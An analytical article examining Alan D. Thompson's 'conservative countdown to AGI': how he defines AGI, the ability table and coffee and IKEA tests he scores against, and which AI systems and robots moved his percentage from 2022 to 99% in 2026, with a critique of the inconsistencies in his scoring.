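# Alan D. Thompson's "conservative countdown to AGI": how the percentage works and what it shows

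## What is Thompson's countdown, and what does it count as AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical machine that could match people across the whole range of mental tasks, rather than at one task such as chess or translation. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how near such a machine is. Alan D. Thompson, an Australian AI commentator, gives his own estimate of progress as a single percentage on a public web page, *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* (2020–2026). Despite its name, the countdown runs upwards, with 100% standing for AGI. The first ten points stand for the foundational work of Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Marvin Minsky and others. Thompson has had the figure at 99% since September 2026.

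By his own account in *AI Consultant*, the biography on his website, Thompson earned a degree in computer science, AI and psychology in 2004, chaired Mensa International's committee for gifted families for two terms, and left Mensa after a 2020 article to return to AI. He now writes The Memo, a subscription newsletter, and maintains the Models Table, a database of large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT). A Northern Territory government page, OBM's *Dr Alan D Thompson*, describes the degree and Mensa role in nearly the same words, so it is not an independent check on his account.

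A long table of dated entries appears below the headline figure, newest first, each with a short summary and links. Some entries have a percentage. In May 2022, Thompson logged Gato, a DeepMind system that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, and raised the countdown from 31% to 39%. Not every entry with a percentage raises the countdown. Two months later he logged the AI-designed circuits in an NVIDIA chip, again at 39%. Other entries are marked INFO instead, which Thompson uses for news he considers relevant but does not count, including executives' remarks and job advertisements. He marked a February 2021 entry INFO although it was about a computer-made map of odours that reached human level at describing smells, and smell is on his list of the abilities a machine needs.

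### Three wordings of AGI

Thompson gives three different definitions of AGI. The first is a machine that performs "at the level of an average (median) human". He calls the next stage artificial superintelligence (ASI), a machine at the level of a human expert in practically any field. A few lines later, he defines AGI as a machine that understands the world at least as well as "any human, in practically every field" and can also interact with the world through a body. His short version is a machine "as good or better than a human in every aspect".

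These definitions set different bars. A machine that understands practically every field as well as any human would understand medicine as well as the best physician alive, and likewise for other fields. That is at or above the expert level that Thompson reserves for ASI. The short version leaves open which human he means, but it omits the word "practically". A machine that outperformed everyone at law and physics but had no sense of smell would therefore fail it.

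Thompson mostly scores against the median human. When Google's Gemini Ultra model scored 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in December 2023, he compared that with two human scores: 34.5% for average people, which he labelled "AGI", and 89.8% for experts, which he labelled "ASI". In July 2025 he left the percentage unchanged after xAI's Grok 4 model did well on exams, pending "further average human-like capabilities". When Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed a definition based on a well-educated, highly proficient person, he objected that AGI "has always been about median capabilities", which contradicts the "any human" wording.

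Thompson seems to keep the breadth requirement from the short version of his definition. A model that far exceeds the median human in mathematics still needs physical skills to qualify. He therefore requires roughly median ability in nearly every skill, though he does not always apply this standard. In March 2025, for example, he added a percentage point for the first fully AI-written paper to pass peer review, which the median human has never done.

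### The median human

Thompson illustrates the median with a 30-year-old woman from India who works as a product manager, "or in agriculture or medicine". She speaks two languages, will read 700 books in her lifetime and can hold about seven items in working memory. Her SAT score (the American college-entrance exam) is around 1050 out of 1600, and her IQ is around 100. She can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but she cannot build a house.

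Strictly speaking, this median human doesn't exist, because a median needs a quantity that runs from low to high, and nationality and occupation do not. The SAT figure is the midpoint among people who take an American exam, which is far from the midpoint of humanity. Thompson says only that the median human "may" fit the description. The description works better as a reminder of how ordinary the target is. The last item helps show this, because he doesn't expect skilled building work of AGI, whereas a machine as good as any human in practically every field would presumably need to be able to do it.

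Thompson then turns most of the sketch into a table of abilities, adds truthfulness and the senses, and gives successive systems a tick or a cross for each ability. The right-hand column below lists what a machine would have to do to get each tick.

| Group | Row | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Works as a product manager | Do a skilled office job: decide what a product needs and coordinate the people who make it |
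| | Speaks 2 languages | Hold a conversation in either |
| | Will read 700 books | Take in a lifetime's worth of text |
| | Recalls roughly 7 items | Keep a short list in mind while using it |
| | SAT around 1050 | Match the middle scorer on a school-leaver's exam |
| | IQ around 100 | Match the middle scorer on an intelligence test |
| | Truthful | Keep to accepted facts and make nothing up |
| Basic human abilities | See | Interpret images |
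| | Hear | Detect tone in speech and music |
| | Taste | Detect flavour |
| | Touch | Detect temperature, texture and pressure |
| | Smell | Detect fragrance |
| | Proprioception | Know where the parts of its body are |
| Embodiment | Makes coffee in a strange kitchen | Find and use unfamiliar equipment, with no pre-programmed routine |
| | Assembles IKEA furniture | Fit and fasten parts into a finished piece, again with no pre-programmed routine |

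The rows vary widely in difficulty. Reading 700 books is trivial for a language model, whose training text is far larger, and so is holding seven items. But Thompson also wants answers "without confabulation or hallucination", and no median human would meet that standard if it were taken literally, because people often misremember and fill gaps. He gives no level for the senses. He presumably wants something closer to a person feeling that a cup is too hot and reacting, but a kitchen thermometer would meet the temperature requirement as written.

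It is also unclear which machine gets some of the ticks. The first two columns are for named models, GPT-4 and Gemini, the third is headed "LLM + Robot", and the last two are headed 2025 and 2026. A column for a year can combine ticks from several systems, such as one that sits exams and another that handles screws, but each of Thompson's definitions describes a single machine.

### The cup of coffee

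The coffee row comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who told the Brazilian magazine IDG Now, "We never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never." Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) discusses the interview at length. Wozniak reasoned that a person spends 10 or 20 years learning everything the job involves, from opening doors properly to recognising a coffee machine, and that a computer would have to learn it all too, because nobody could program it in.

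A participant at a University of Tennessee meeting on a road map for AGI turned the remark into a test. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives the rules. The robot starts outside a typical house or apartment. It must ring or knock, explain itself to a householder who has agreed to the test but has no link to the team, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but not receive physical help. The proposer guessed that a ten-year-old could manage this in the vast majority of homes after a week of instruction and practice. The argument for using coffee to test generality is that anybody who only wanted the drink would build a coffeemaker into the robot, so the only economical way to pass is to build a machine that can learn household chores in general.

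Later wordings of the test require less. In the version in Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, the machine enters an average American home, finds the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, adds water and pushes the right buttons. There is no householder, so the machine doesn't have to hold a conversation or make the coffee to her taste. Thompson's list of milestones, which places the test at around 80%, has the machine walk into a strange house, "navigate available tools" and make the coffee from scratch. His ability table mentions only a strange kitchen. A robot wheeled up to an unfamiliar counter could earn the tick in that table and still fail at the doorbell under the Foresight rules. Assembly Magazine reports that Wozniak has also dared some entrepreneur to build a robot that can walk into his own house and brew a perfect cup.

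### Does general intelligence need a body?

Many people who write about AGI would leave out the coffee and furniture tasks, and Thompson acknowledges that some approaches to AGI bypass robotics entirely. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* includes a reader's objection based on the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was gradually paralysed by motor neurone disease (ALS). The reader argues that curing Hawking would not have made him more intelligent, and that putting GPT-4 into a Boston Dynamics robot would likewise make it more useful but no smarter.

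Thompson answers with three "additional considerations". He begins with a definition of intelligence that includes the ability "to deal with new or trying situations", and asks how anything without a body could deal with a new physical situation. That depends on what "deal with" covers. Faced with a flooded kitchen, Hawking could have worked out which valve to close and told somebody to close it. He would have needed a different body only if "deal with" included turning the valve himself. Thompson has a point, though, because some physical problems are solved partly by feel. Someone pouring from an unfamiliar pot corrects as the liquid moves, which is a different skill from giving good advice about pouring. Some abilities therefore can't be exercised without a body, but it doesn't follow that a mind without those abilities is unintelligent.

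Thompson next points out that Hawking had full use of his body for more than two decades before the disease set in. Hawking may not have made his discoveries in gravitational physics if he had never fallen over, held a pen or played with a ball. But this concerns how one man acquired his intelligence, and he kept it after he could no longer move. A person who never had the use of their limbs would be a better test, and Thompson does not discuss one. It also doesn't follow that a machine must learn the way a child does. Language models learn from text written by people who had these physical experiences, and how much they can come to understand about the physical world this way is an open empirical question.

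The third reply concerns testing. Thompson notes that the major IQ tests for under-18s, such as the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet scales, include tasks with blocks, toys and other objects. But an examiner who asks a child to copy a pattern with blocks is mainly testing spatial reasoning, which the child shows by moving the blocks. The examiner would learn little about that reasoning from the low score of a child with paralysed hands. Thompson also separates the two in his own table, where he lists IQ among the cognitive abilities and puts manual tasks in their own group.

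The second and third replies are about how human intelligence develops and how psychologists measure it, so neither answers the reader's point. Thompson makes a better argument elsewhere on the page, in his response to Hendrycks and co-authors, who leave out physical abilities. He says that an intelligence that cannot physically interact with the world "is not general". This argument depends on the word "general" rather than "intelligence". If AGI means a machine that can do what an ordinary person can do, then it must be able to make coffee. That standard is coherent, but it also implies, awkwardly, that Hawking in his later years did not have general intelligence. Thompson would have to accept that or explain why the standard applies only to machines.

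### What "conservative" means

Thompson doesn't explain on the page why he calls the countdown "conservative", and a fuller explanation from him is hard to find elsewhere. The closest he comes is calling his definition of AGI "slightly stricter" because it includes acting on the physical world.

The countdown's strictness has affected its score. In March 2023, when Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI, Thompson put the countdown at 48% and noted that it "requires physical embodiment to get to 60%". His standard for mental ability is lower than that of Hendrycks and co-authors, because he requires the ability of an average person and they require that of a highly proficient one. "Conservative" also doesn't describe a cautious temperament, as his biography repeats without objection the label "hyper-optimist" from The Joe Rogan Experience.

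Thompson has not always been consistent about what counts as having a body, which determines how strict his physical requirement is. In a February 2025 entry, found in the March 2025 copy of *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, he wrote that once models that handle images and sound as well as text came together with humanoid robots, "we will hit 100% on this countdown". That same month he logged Helix, a model from the robotics company Figure that combined vision, language and control of a humanoid's movements, but he scored it at 90%.

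## What took the figure from 39% in 2022 to 88% in 2024?

Thompson awarded the first 30 points in blocks of ten. He gave ten for the early foundations, then moved the countdown to 20% for the Transformer, the neural-network design that Google introduced in 2017 and that underlies today's language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, brought it to 30%. As evidence, he cited the opinion of Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, that GPT-3 was already AGI. In June 2021 Thompson added one point because Google had used AI to design circuits in its own AI chips.

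### Gato

Thompson raised the figure by eight points for Gato in May 2022, the largest rise since GPT-3. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato as a single network with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 604 tasks. The researchers turned text, images, button presses and the joint positions of a robot arm into one stream of tokens, the small units that a language model reads and writes. The network learned to predict the next piece of text or the next action, mostly from recordings of AI agents that were each already good at one task. Before testing Gato on a control task, the researchers normally showed it a successful demonstration.

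Gato reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores zero. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 of the 51 Atari games in one part of its training. With a real robot arm, it had 20 seconds to stack a red block on a blue one while ignoring a green one.

Gato's breadth was new, and breadth is central to Thompson's definition. But it scored below the average player in more than half of those games, and stacking blocks is much simpler than assembling furniture. *A Generalist Agent* was also meant to show the value of training one network on everything, but the results were mixed. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a survey of research on AI that acts in physical or simulated spaces, concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from the shared framework. If so, Gato was partly a large collection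 of separate skills in one network.

### The main rises of 2023 and 2024

The countdown stayed at 39% for the rest of 2022. The table lists the main rises over the next two years, with the reasons Thompson gives in *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*.

| Date | System | Change | Points | Thompson's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | PaLM-E (Google) | 41% to 42% | 1 | Plans long tasks in several stages from images and language |
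| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 42% to 48% | 6 | Microsoft researchers call it an early, incomplete AGI |
| July 2023 | RT-2 (Google DeepMind) | 52% to 54% | 2 | Robot control model doubles performance in unseen situations, to an average of 62% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | 56% to 61% | 5 | Passes 90% on the MMLU exam; handles text, images, sound and video |
| December 2023 | FunSearch (DeepMind) | 61% to 64% | 3 | A language model helps make a new mathematical discovery |
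| February 2024 | Sora (OpenAI) | 66% to 70% | 4 | Video generator that simulates the physical world in motion |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 76% to 81% | 5 | Reaches the ceiling of major exams and of Thompson's own test |
| October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | 81% to 83% | 2 | Operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing |
| December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI) | 84% to 88% | 4 | New best results in science, mathematics and programming |

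These nine entries account for 32 of the 49 points between 39% and 88%. Every other rise was worth one or two points.

Thompson sometimes awarded points before systems reached human-level performance. He added two points for computer use in October 2024. Three months later he logged OpenAI's Operator, another computer-use system, which scored 38.1% on a test of computer tasks where people scored 72.4%. In early December 2024 he also added a point for Genie 2, a DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D worlds, because he expected companies to train humanoid robots in such worlds. He acknowledged that DeepMind had not demonstrated any specific real-world use.

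### The evidence for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, o1 and o3

Thompson raised his figure by six points, to 48%, for GPT-4 without citing a test score. He relied on the Microsoft researchers' judgement, which he quoted fairly, including their qualification that this early AGI was "still incomplete". He added that their paper's deleted original title was "First Contact With an AGI System". The sentence he quoted contains no number, so 48% was his own estimate of how incomplete GPT-4 was. Hendrycks and co-authors, using a different standard, later put GPT-4 at 27%.

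Thompson did not always add points for an expert's opinion either. In October 2023, Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that AGI was "already here", and Thompson marked the entry INFO. Perhaps he treated it differently from GPT-4 because GPT-4 was a new system and the Google essay was only commentary. If so, he gave the points for GPT-4's abilities, and the Microsoft quotation is a poor guide to how he valued those abilities.

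The evidence for Gemini Ultra is more precise. In *Gemini* (2023), Google's Gemini Team reported that the model scored 90.04% on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, compared with 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for the best earlier model. Thompson gives all three numbers correctly but leaves out how the team obtained the first. The model answered each question several times, for example 8 or 32, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the attempts agreed, the team used their shared answer; otherwise, it used the answer the model gave without written reasoning. The 90.04% therefore measures the model combined with this voting procedure, and it is about a quarter of a percentage point above the experts' score.

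The team also warned that training data can affect benchmark results. On HellaSwag, a different test, they found that a hundred extra training steps on selected web pages raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%. They reported HellaSwag results only in a setting with such material removed.

It is less clear why the MMLU score should have moved the countdown. The best earlier model had already scored more than twice Thompson's AGI mark of 34.5%, and by his labels, outscoring experts is progress towards ASI. His second reason fits his definition of AGI better, because Gemini could take in images and sound, and his list of human abilities includes seeing and hearing.

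Thompson (2024) announced the rise from 76% to 81% in *Special edition*, an issue of The Memo sent within hours of o1's release on 12 September. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a problem before responding, sometimes for 20 or 30 seconds. Thompson gave its MMLU score as 92.3%, compared with 88.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But 92.3% was the score of the "final model", which the public could not yet use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes tests of the two versions then available, o1-preview and o1-mini, and dates the release of the full model to 5 December.

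Thompson's other MMLU figure for o1 was 90.8%. In his June entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.4% when it reasoned step by step, as o1 does. With those two figures, o1's lead shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.4.

The gap was larger on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where o1 scored 78.3% and Claude 67.2%. This is good evidence that scientific reasoning had advanced. Thompson also wrote that o1 had reached the "ceiling" of the test, but the evidence for that is weaker, because he took the 74% ceiling from one version of GPQA (Extended) and o1's score from another (Diamond). Claude had already passed the 65% that he gives for people with PhDs in the relevant field.

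His remaining evidence was a test of his own, the ALPrompts. Before o1, no language model had scored more than two out of five on the version for the second half of 2024. o1 consistently got full marks. Thompson had thought this was a long way off and wrote that he would be "re-evaluating my life's work". His surprise partly explains why the rise was so large, but a very short test written and run by one person can't justify much of it.

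OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. Thompson listed it in the 99.8th percentile on the competitive programming site Codeforces, with scores of 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, 96.7% on AIME (a competition mathematics exam) and 25.2% on FrontierMath (a set of research-level mathematics problems). A month earlier, the mathematician Timothy Gowers had said that getting even one FrontierMath question right was well beyond the AI of the time. In *o3 oh my*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's Nat McAleese as saying that the company had tested o3 on recent programming contests the model had not seen. McAleese gave it an estimated Codeforces rating of over 2,700, which would place it among the best competitors in the world.

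These results were a large advance for the time, though again mostly in areas where models were already far above the median human. Thompson played down stronger evidence for generality, which was o3's score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, reported that o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (quoted in Willison, 2024). AI had taken four years to get from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still saw an ability to adapt that no earlier GPT model had shown. Thompson linked to the results and added that the benchmark "fails to capture the essential dynamics of AI performance".

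He also awarded the points before the public could use o3. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) describes the announcement as a preview and says the first public release, the smaller o3-mini, was expected in late January. When the full o3 came out in April 2025, Thompson marked it INFO because he had already counted it at 88%. Hendrycks and co-authors again reached a much lower figure. In AI Frontiers, members of that group put GPT-5, which Thompson considers comparable to o3, roughly halfway to AGI.

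### The three thresholds

Thompson had attached conditions to three values of the countdown. Around 50%, AI would be helpful, honest and harmless, with a focus on truthfulness. Around 60%, a large language model would drive a robot that could move and handle objects on its own. Around 80%, a machine would pass the coffee test. The countdown had passed all three by September 2024.

The figure reached 50% in June 2023, when Thompson logged a Harvard method called "inference-time intervention". The researchers searched a language model for the attention heads, small components of the network, whose activity best separated true statements from false ones. While the model wrote an answer, they repeatedly shifted the activity of those heads in the direction associated with truth.

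The method could make a model more truthful, but that did not mean models were now truthful. A month later, Thompson logged scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, of 0.69 for Anthropic's Claude 2 and 0.60 for GPT-4. His ability table has a cross for truthfulness in every year before 2026, and he did not write that AI had cleared this milestone until October 2026.

The countdown passed 60% in December 2023 because of Gemini Ultra, a model without a body, although Thompson had written in his GPT-4 entry that reaching 60% required physical embodiment. He had already logged several robots that used language models. RT-2 had taken the figure to 54% in July, and in October he had added a point, to 56%, after Boston Dynamics combined ChatGPT and other language models with Spot, its four-legged robot. These robots may have met the condition, in which case Gemini Ultra only added the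 last few points. But Thompson doesn't say that they did, and his brief entries don't show either one both moving around and handling objects on its own. Later that December he listed Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 humanoid under "Embodiment", but the countdown was already at 61% and he added nothing for it.

The 80% threshold is the hardest to defend. The countdown passed it with o1, a reasoning model with no body. Robots were making coffee by then. In January 2024, Thompson logged Figure 01, a humanoid that learned to make coffee from videos of people doing it, but he did not raise the percentage. In September 2024, just before o1, he listed videos of NEO, a humanoid from the robotics company 1X. He wrote that NEO had walked into an unfamiliar house, "navigate[d] available tools(?)" and made filter coffee from scratch, and he identified this as Wozniak's test.

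Thompson marked the NEO entry INFO, put a question mark beside one of the test's main requirements and left the countdown at 76%. His ability table also has a cross for coffee-making in 2024 and 2025, and he did not claim a pass until 2026. A clear pass by NEO would have justified around 80%, leaving only a small increase for o1 to explain. Instead, he added five points for o1 four days after the second NEO video.

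Thompson may have meant the thresholds as rough forecasts of where the countdown would stand when each ability arrived. The word "around" supports this, and AI abilities need not arrive in a fixed order. If he did, he forecast badly, because the figure rose well ahead of both the truthfulness and coffee milestones. But he used "requires" for the 60% threshold, which makes embodiment a condition. If he had treated all three abilities as conditions, the countdown would have stayed near 50% until October 2026, when he considered the truthfulness milestone met.

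### Later changes to the log

Thompson edits old entries, so the current log is not always what readers saw at the time. He labels some of the changes. His May 2024 entry for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles text, images and sound, is marked "Amended" and describes the model as a "minor update" to the countdown, but it does not give the earlier wording. The log's current figure for that entry, 74%, was in place by 11 June, when Thompson (2024) printed it at the head of that day's issue of The Memo.

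Thompson made other changes without labelling them. In the March 2025 copy of *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a November 2023 entry dismisses the rumour that Q*, an OpenAI mathematics project, was a breakthrough towards AGI as a probable "furphy" (Australian slang for a false report). The November 2026 copy omits this entry. Entries can also appear late. A 2026 copy includes a December 2024 item, scored at 88%, about a device and app for analysing smells, but the March 2025 copy does not.

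Neither change affected the percentage, because Q* was an INFO entry and the entry for the smell device only repeated the 88% already reached with o3. The newsletters from the time also match the log on the larger figures. The September issue gives the rise from 76% to 81% for o1, and Thompson (2024) recorded the move from 83% to 84% for Genie 2 in the 16 December issue, four days before OpenAI announced o3.

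## What moved it from 88% to 99%, and what is the last 1%?

After o3, the countdown took 21 months to rise from 88% to 99%. In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, Thompson attributed nine of those 11 points to robots.

| Date | System | Change | Points | What Thompson logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Helix (Figure) | 88% to 90% | 2 | Humanoids pick up unfamiliar objects and work together |
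| March 2025 | The AI Scientist-v2 (Sakana AI) | 90% to 91% | 1 | AI-written paper passes peer review |
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics (Google DeepMind) | 91% to 92% | 1 | Robot handles objects it has never seen |
| April 2025 | NEO (1X) | 92% to 94% | 2 | Humanoid works on its own in a home |
| September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | 94% to 95% | 1 | Planning model directs a robot; skills carry over between robots |
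| November 2025 | Nested Learning (Google) | 95% to 96% | 1 | Experimental model keeps learning while in use |
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics | 96% to 97% | 1 | Plan to put Gemini Robotics models into Atlas humanoids |
| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2 | 97% to 98% | 1 | Model controls a whole humanoid, down to the fingers |
| September 2026 | Helix 2.5 (Figure) | 98% to 99% | 1 | Humanoid does chores in 30 unfamiliar homes |

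The evidence for these steps varies a lot. Figure's *Helix* describes a slow network that works out what to do and a fast one that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Thompson noted that Gato "was doing some of this nearly 3 years ago", and he had given Gato eight points at the time. The two points for NEO rest on a video and a remark by Eric Jang, 1X's vice-president of AI, that the robot was "a lot more reliable now", and the entry gives no success rate.

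Thompson raised the countdown to 97% for an announcement. Google and Boston Dynamics said they aimed to combine their work, and his entry doesn't describe anything Atlas had done with the new models. In the same month, he logged Helix 02, a working system for controlling a humanoid's whole body. He could have given the point to Helix 02 instead, which would have been better evidence for the same total.

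### Why stronger language models stopped counting

In July 2024, Thompson added a percentage point when two DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold under the same time limits as the human contestants, without tools or internet access. The mathematician Terence Tao had said four weeks earlier that this would not happen at the 2025 contest, but Thompson did not raise the percentage for it.

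Thompson doesn't say in the olympiad entry why he left the figure unchanged. But that month he also left it unchanged for Grok 4 while he waited for more average human abilities, which he suggested Tesla's Optimus robot might supply. Waiting for those abilities fits his median standard, because an average person can't solve olympiad problems. But the same reasoning would have ruled out the point he added for silver in 2024.

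He treated GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to partners in September 2026, the same way. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but Thompson left the countdown at 98% while he waited for progress on "adaptive learning, embodied dexterity, and sensory grounding".

Thompson's decision to award no points for SimpleBench is harder to explain. The test uses trick questions about everyday situations, and a group of nine people without special expertise scored 83.7%. Every leading model scored lower for nearly two years, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 86.6% in September 2026. Thompson wrote that no public text-only benchmark remained on which an average human reliably beat the best models. His definition of AGI is based on exactly that comparison. Presumably he had already counted ordinary reasoning as finished, in which case he awarded some of the earlier points too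 soon.

### Helix 2.5 and the coffee test

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced Helix 2.5 on 17 September with four hours of video from 30 homes the company had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report on Figure's own write-up, gives the rules. In a tidying trial, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. In a towel trial, it had to fold the towels completely and put them in a basket. To make a bed, it had to pull the pillows and the corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave them flat. Figure gave no partial credit and failed any trial in which a person stepped in for safety.

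Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to another Chinese report, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure also trained a second model with the same design and the same examples of the three chores but without pretraining, and it succeeded in 9% of trials.

The pretraining used Index, a collection of recordings of people doing physical tasks. Figure had tried to buy such data, but *Introducing Index* explains that vendors could not supply enough of it at the quality and variety needed, so the company built an app to collect it from the public. 腾讯科技 reports that Index now grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, equivalent to about 2,100 people recording at once.

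Since the two models differed only in pretraining, this is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot work in a new home. Figure ran the test itself, though, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say the model doesn't generalise at all. That seems too strong, since the robot succeeded more than half the time in homes it had never entered. But the test was "zero-shot", meaning without training for the particular task or place, only in a narrow sense. Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it.

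Thompson says Helix 2.5 fulfils Wozniak's coffee test. He has a case for the part about working in a strange house, because Helix 2.5 did chores in many of them. But the robot did not look for a coffee machine, fill anything with water or press any buttons. Figure would presumably have to train it to make coffee, as it did for the other chores, and then test it in new kitchens.

In one video described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a person helped the robot by handing it the basket for the toys. The robot tidied that room in about a minute and a half, and when it failed to grasp the last toy, it tried again from another angle. It took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

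Reliability is also a problem. In July, Thompson had kept the furniture test open because a robot's 36% success rate at screwing in a light bulb was below that of a median human. An average adult can make a bed far more than 56% of the time. The all-or-nothing marking does make the robot look clumsier than it was. If it tidied all 14 toys in 56% of trials, it would have handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. Even so, it would leave the job unfinished nearly half the time.

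Other robots in Thompson's log have come closer to making coffee. In May 2026 he listed GENE-26.5, a model from Genesis AI that made a smoothie and completed a four-minute cooking task with more than 20 steps, including cracking an egg with one hand. In July he listed new hands for NEO that could pour tea. He didn't raise the countdown for either, and neither entry mentions an unfamiliar house. For a convincing pass, a robot would have to do this kind of kitchen work in an unfamiliar home, like the ones Figure used.

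### The IKEA test

Thompson's other physical test is to assemble flat-pack furniture about as reliably as an average person. He says its core motions are turning screws, inserting parts precisely, and reaching down to the floor and up to a shelf. His summary of DeepMind's results for Gemini Robotics 2 includes a success rate for each motion.

| Task | Robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Apollo 2 humanoid with SharpaWave hand | 92% |
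| Screw in a light bulb | Apollo 2 humanoid with SharpaWave hand | 36% |
| Insert a part precisely | Franka Duo with grippers | 89.6% |
| Pick up an object from a shelf | Apollo 2 humanoid with Inspire hands | 76.3% |
| Pick up an object from the floor | Apollo 2 humanoid with Inspire hands | 45.7% |

The gap between the two bulb tasks matters for assembling furniture. A bulb already in its socket is lined up with the thread, so the robot only has to grip and turn it. To screw one in, the robot must first find the right angle and catch the thread, as it would with a bolt in a table leg.

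Small failure rates also add up over a long job. Suppose a bookcase needs 20 insertions and the robot gets each one right 89.6% of the time. Without second attempts, it would complete all 20 about 11% of the time. To finish nine bookcases in ten, it would need to succeed at more than 99% of the insertions. A robot that detects its mistakes can try again, which improves the odds considerably, but it may not detect that a panel is back to front until several steps later.

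Epoch AI, a research group, has a furniture benchmark that covers this part of the job. A model looks at photographs, spots errors in the assembly and says what to do next. Thompson reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 80%. This is useful evidence about understanding the task, but the benchmark doesn't test physical assembly. For manual work, Thompson also cites a score of 10% for inserting parts with millimetre tolerances. The table gives 89.6% for "precise" insertion, which suggests that results depend heavily on how tight the fit is.

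In November 2026 Thompson logged a newer model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, and left the countdown at 99%. He still describes the IKEA test as open in his entries, but his ability table already has a tick for furniture assembly in 2026. The entries are more reliable because they include his reasons and the robot results support them.

### Learning after training

Thompson also wants adaptive learning, by which he means that a model keeps learning after training without losing what it has already learned. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters, or weights, before releasing it. They can work around this limit in several ways, which Thompson has treated differently.

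ChatGPT's memory feature, which Thompson marked INFO in April 2025, lets the system refer back to earlier conversations, though OpenAI says it "doesn't retain every detail". Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, goes further and retrains its Composer model on users' reactions, as often as every five hours. He recorded a 2.28% increase in the share of the model's edits that users kept, and marked that INFO too.

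Thompson gave a point to Nested Learning, in which a model changes itself while people are using it. The researchers reported that their test model, HOPE, did better than standard designs at language and reasoning tasks. Five months later, ByteDance and Peking University published another way for a model to update some of its weights during use. Thompson called it a "stepping stone" and gave it no points. Both were research methods rather than finished products, so it's hard to see why only one earned a point, unless it was for being first.

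Robots have made quicker progress on a related skill. GEN-1.5, a model from Generalist AI that Thompson logged in August 2026, can copy a new task from a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, such as opening jars and working zippers. However, the demonstration doesn't change the model's weights and has to fit into a 30-second window of recent experience, so the model doesn't retain the skill as a person would. When the developers briefly trained it on five minutes of data for each task, its success rate rose to 83%.

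Thompson's log also covers a Google framework named after sleep, which did not raise the countdown either. A fair test of adaptive learning would be to teach a model an unfamiliar job over several weeks, then check whether it had kept both the new skill and its old ones.

### Touch, temperature and taste

The remaining sensory gaps are touch, temperature and taste, with the best evidence of progress in touch. In June 2026 Thompson logged T-Rex, a system from UC Berkeley, NVIDIA and Stanford that uses rapid feedback from touch sensors to control robotic hands. The researchers trained it with 100 hours of data rich in touch readings and tested it on 12 tasks, including moving eggs and turning pages. It succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 35% for the best alternative.

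These results show touch helping a robot do things, which is more informative than the presence of a sensor. They have little bearing on temperature and none on taste. Even so, Thompson's table has a tick for touch in 2026 and includes temperature in its description of touch, but his entries treat both touch and temperature as unfinished.

### Has AI become truthful?

In October 2026 Thompson declared the truthfulness milestone cleared, citing the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. Beside the milestone, he quotes a prediction by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025".

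The name "hallucination rate" is misleading, because the measure covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model guessed rather than admitting that it didn't know. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30, its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, although only 10% of its responses were false. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

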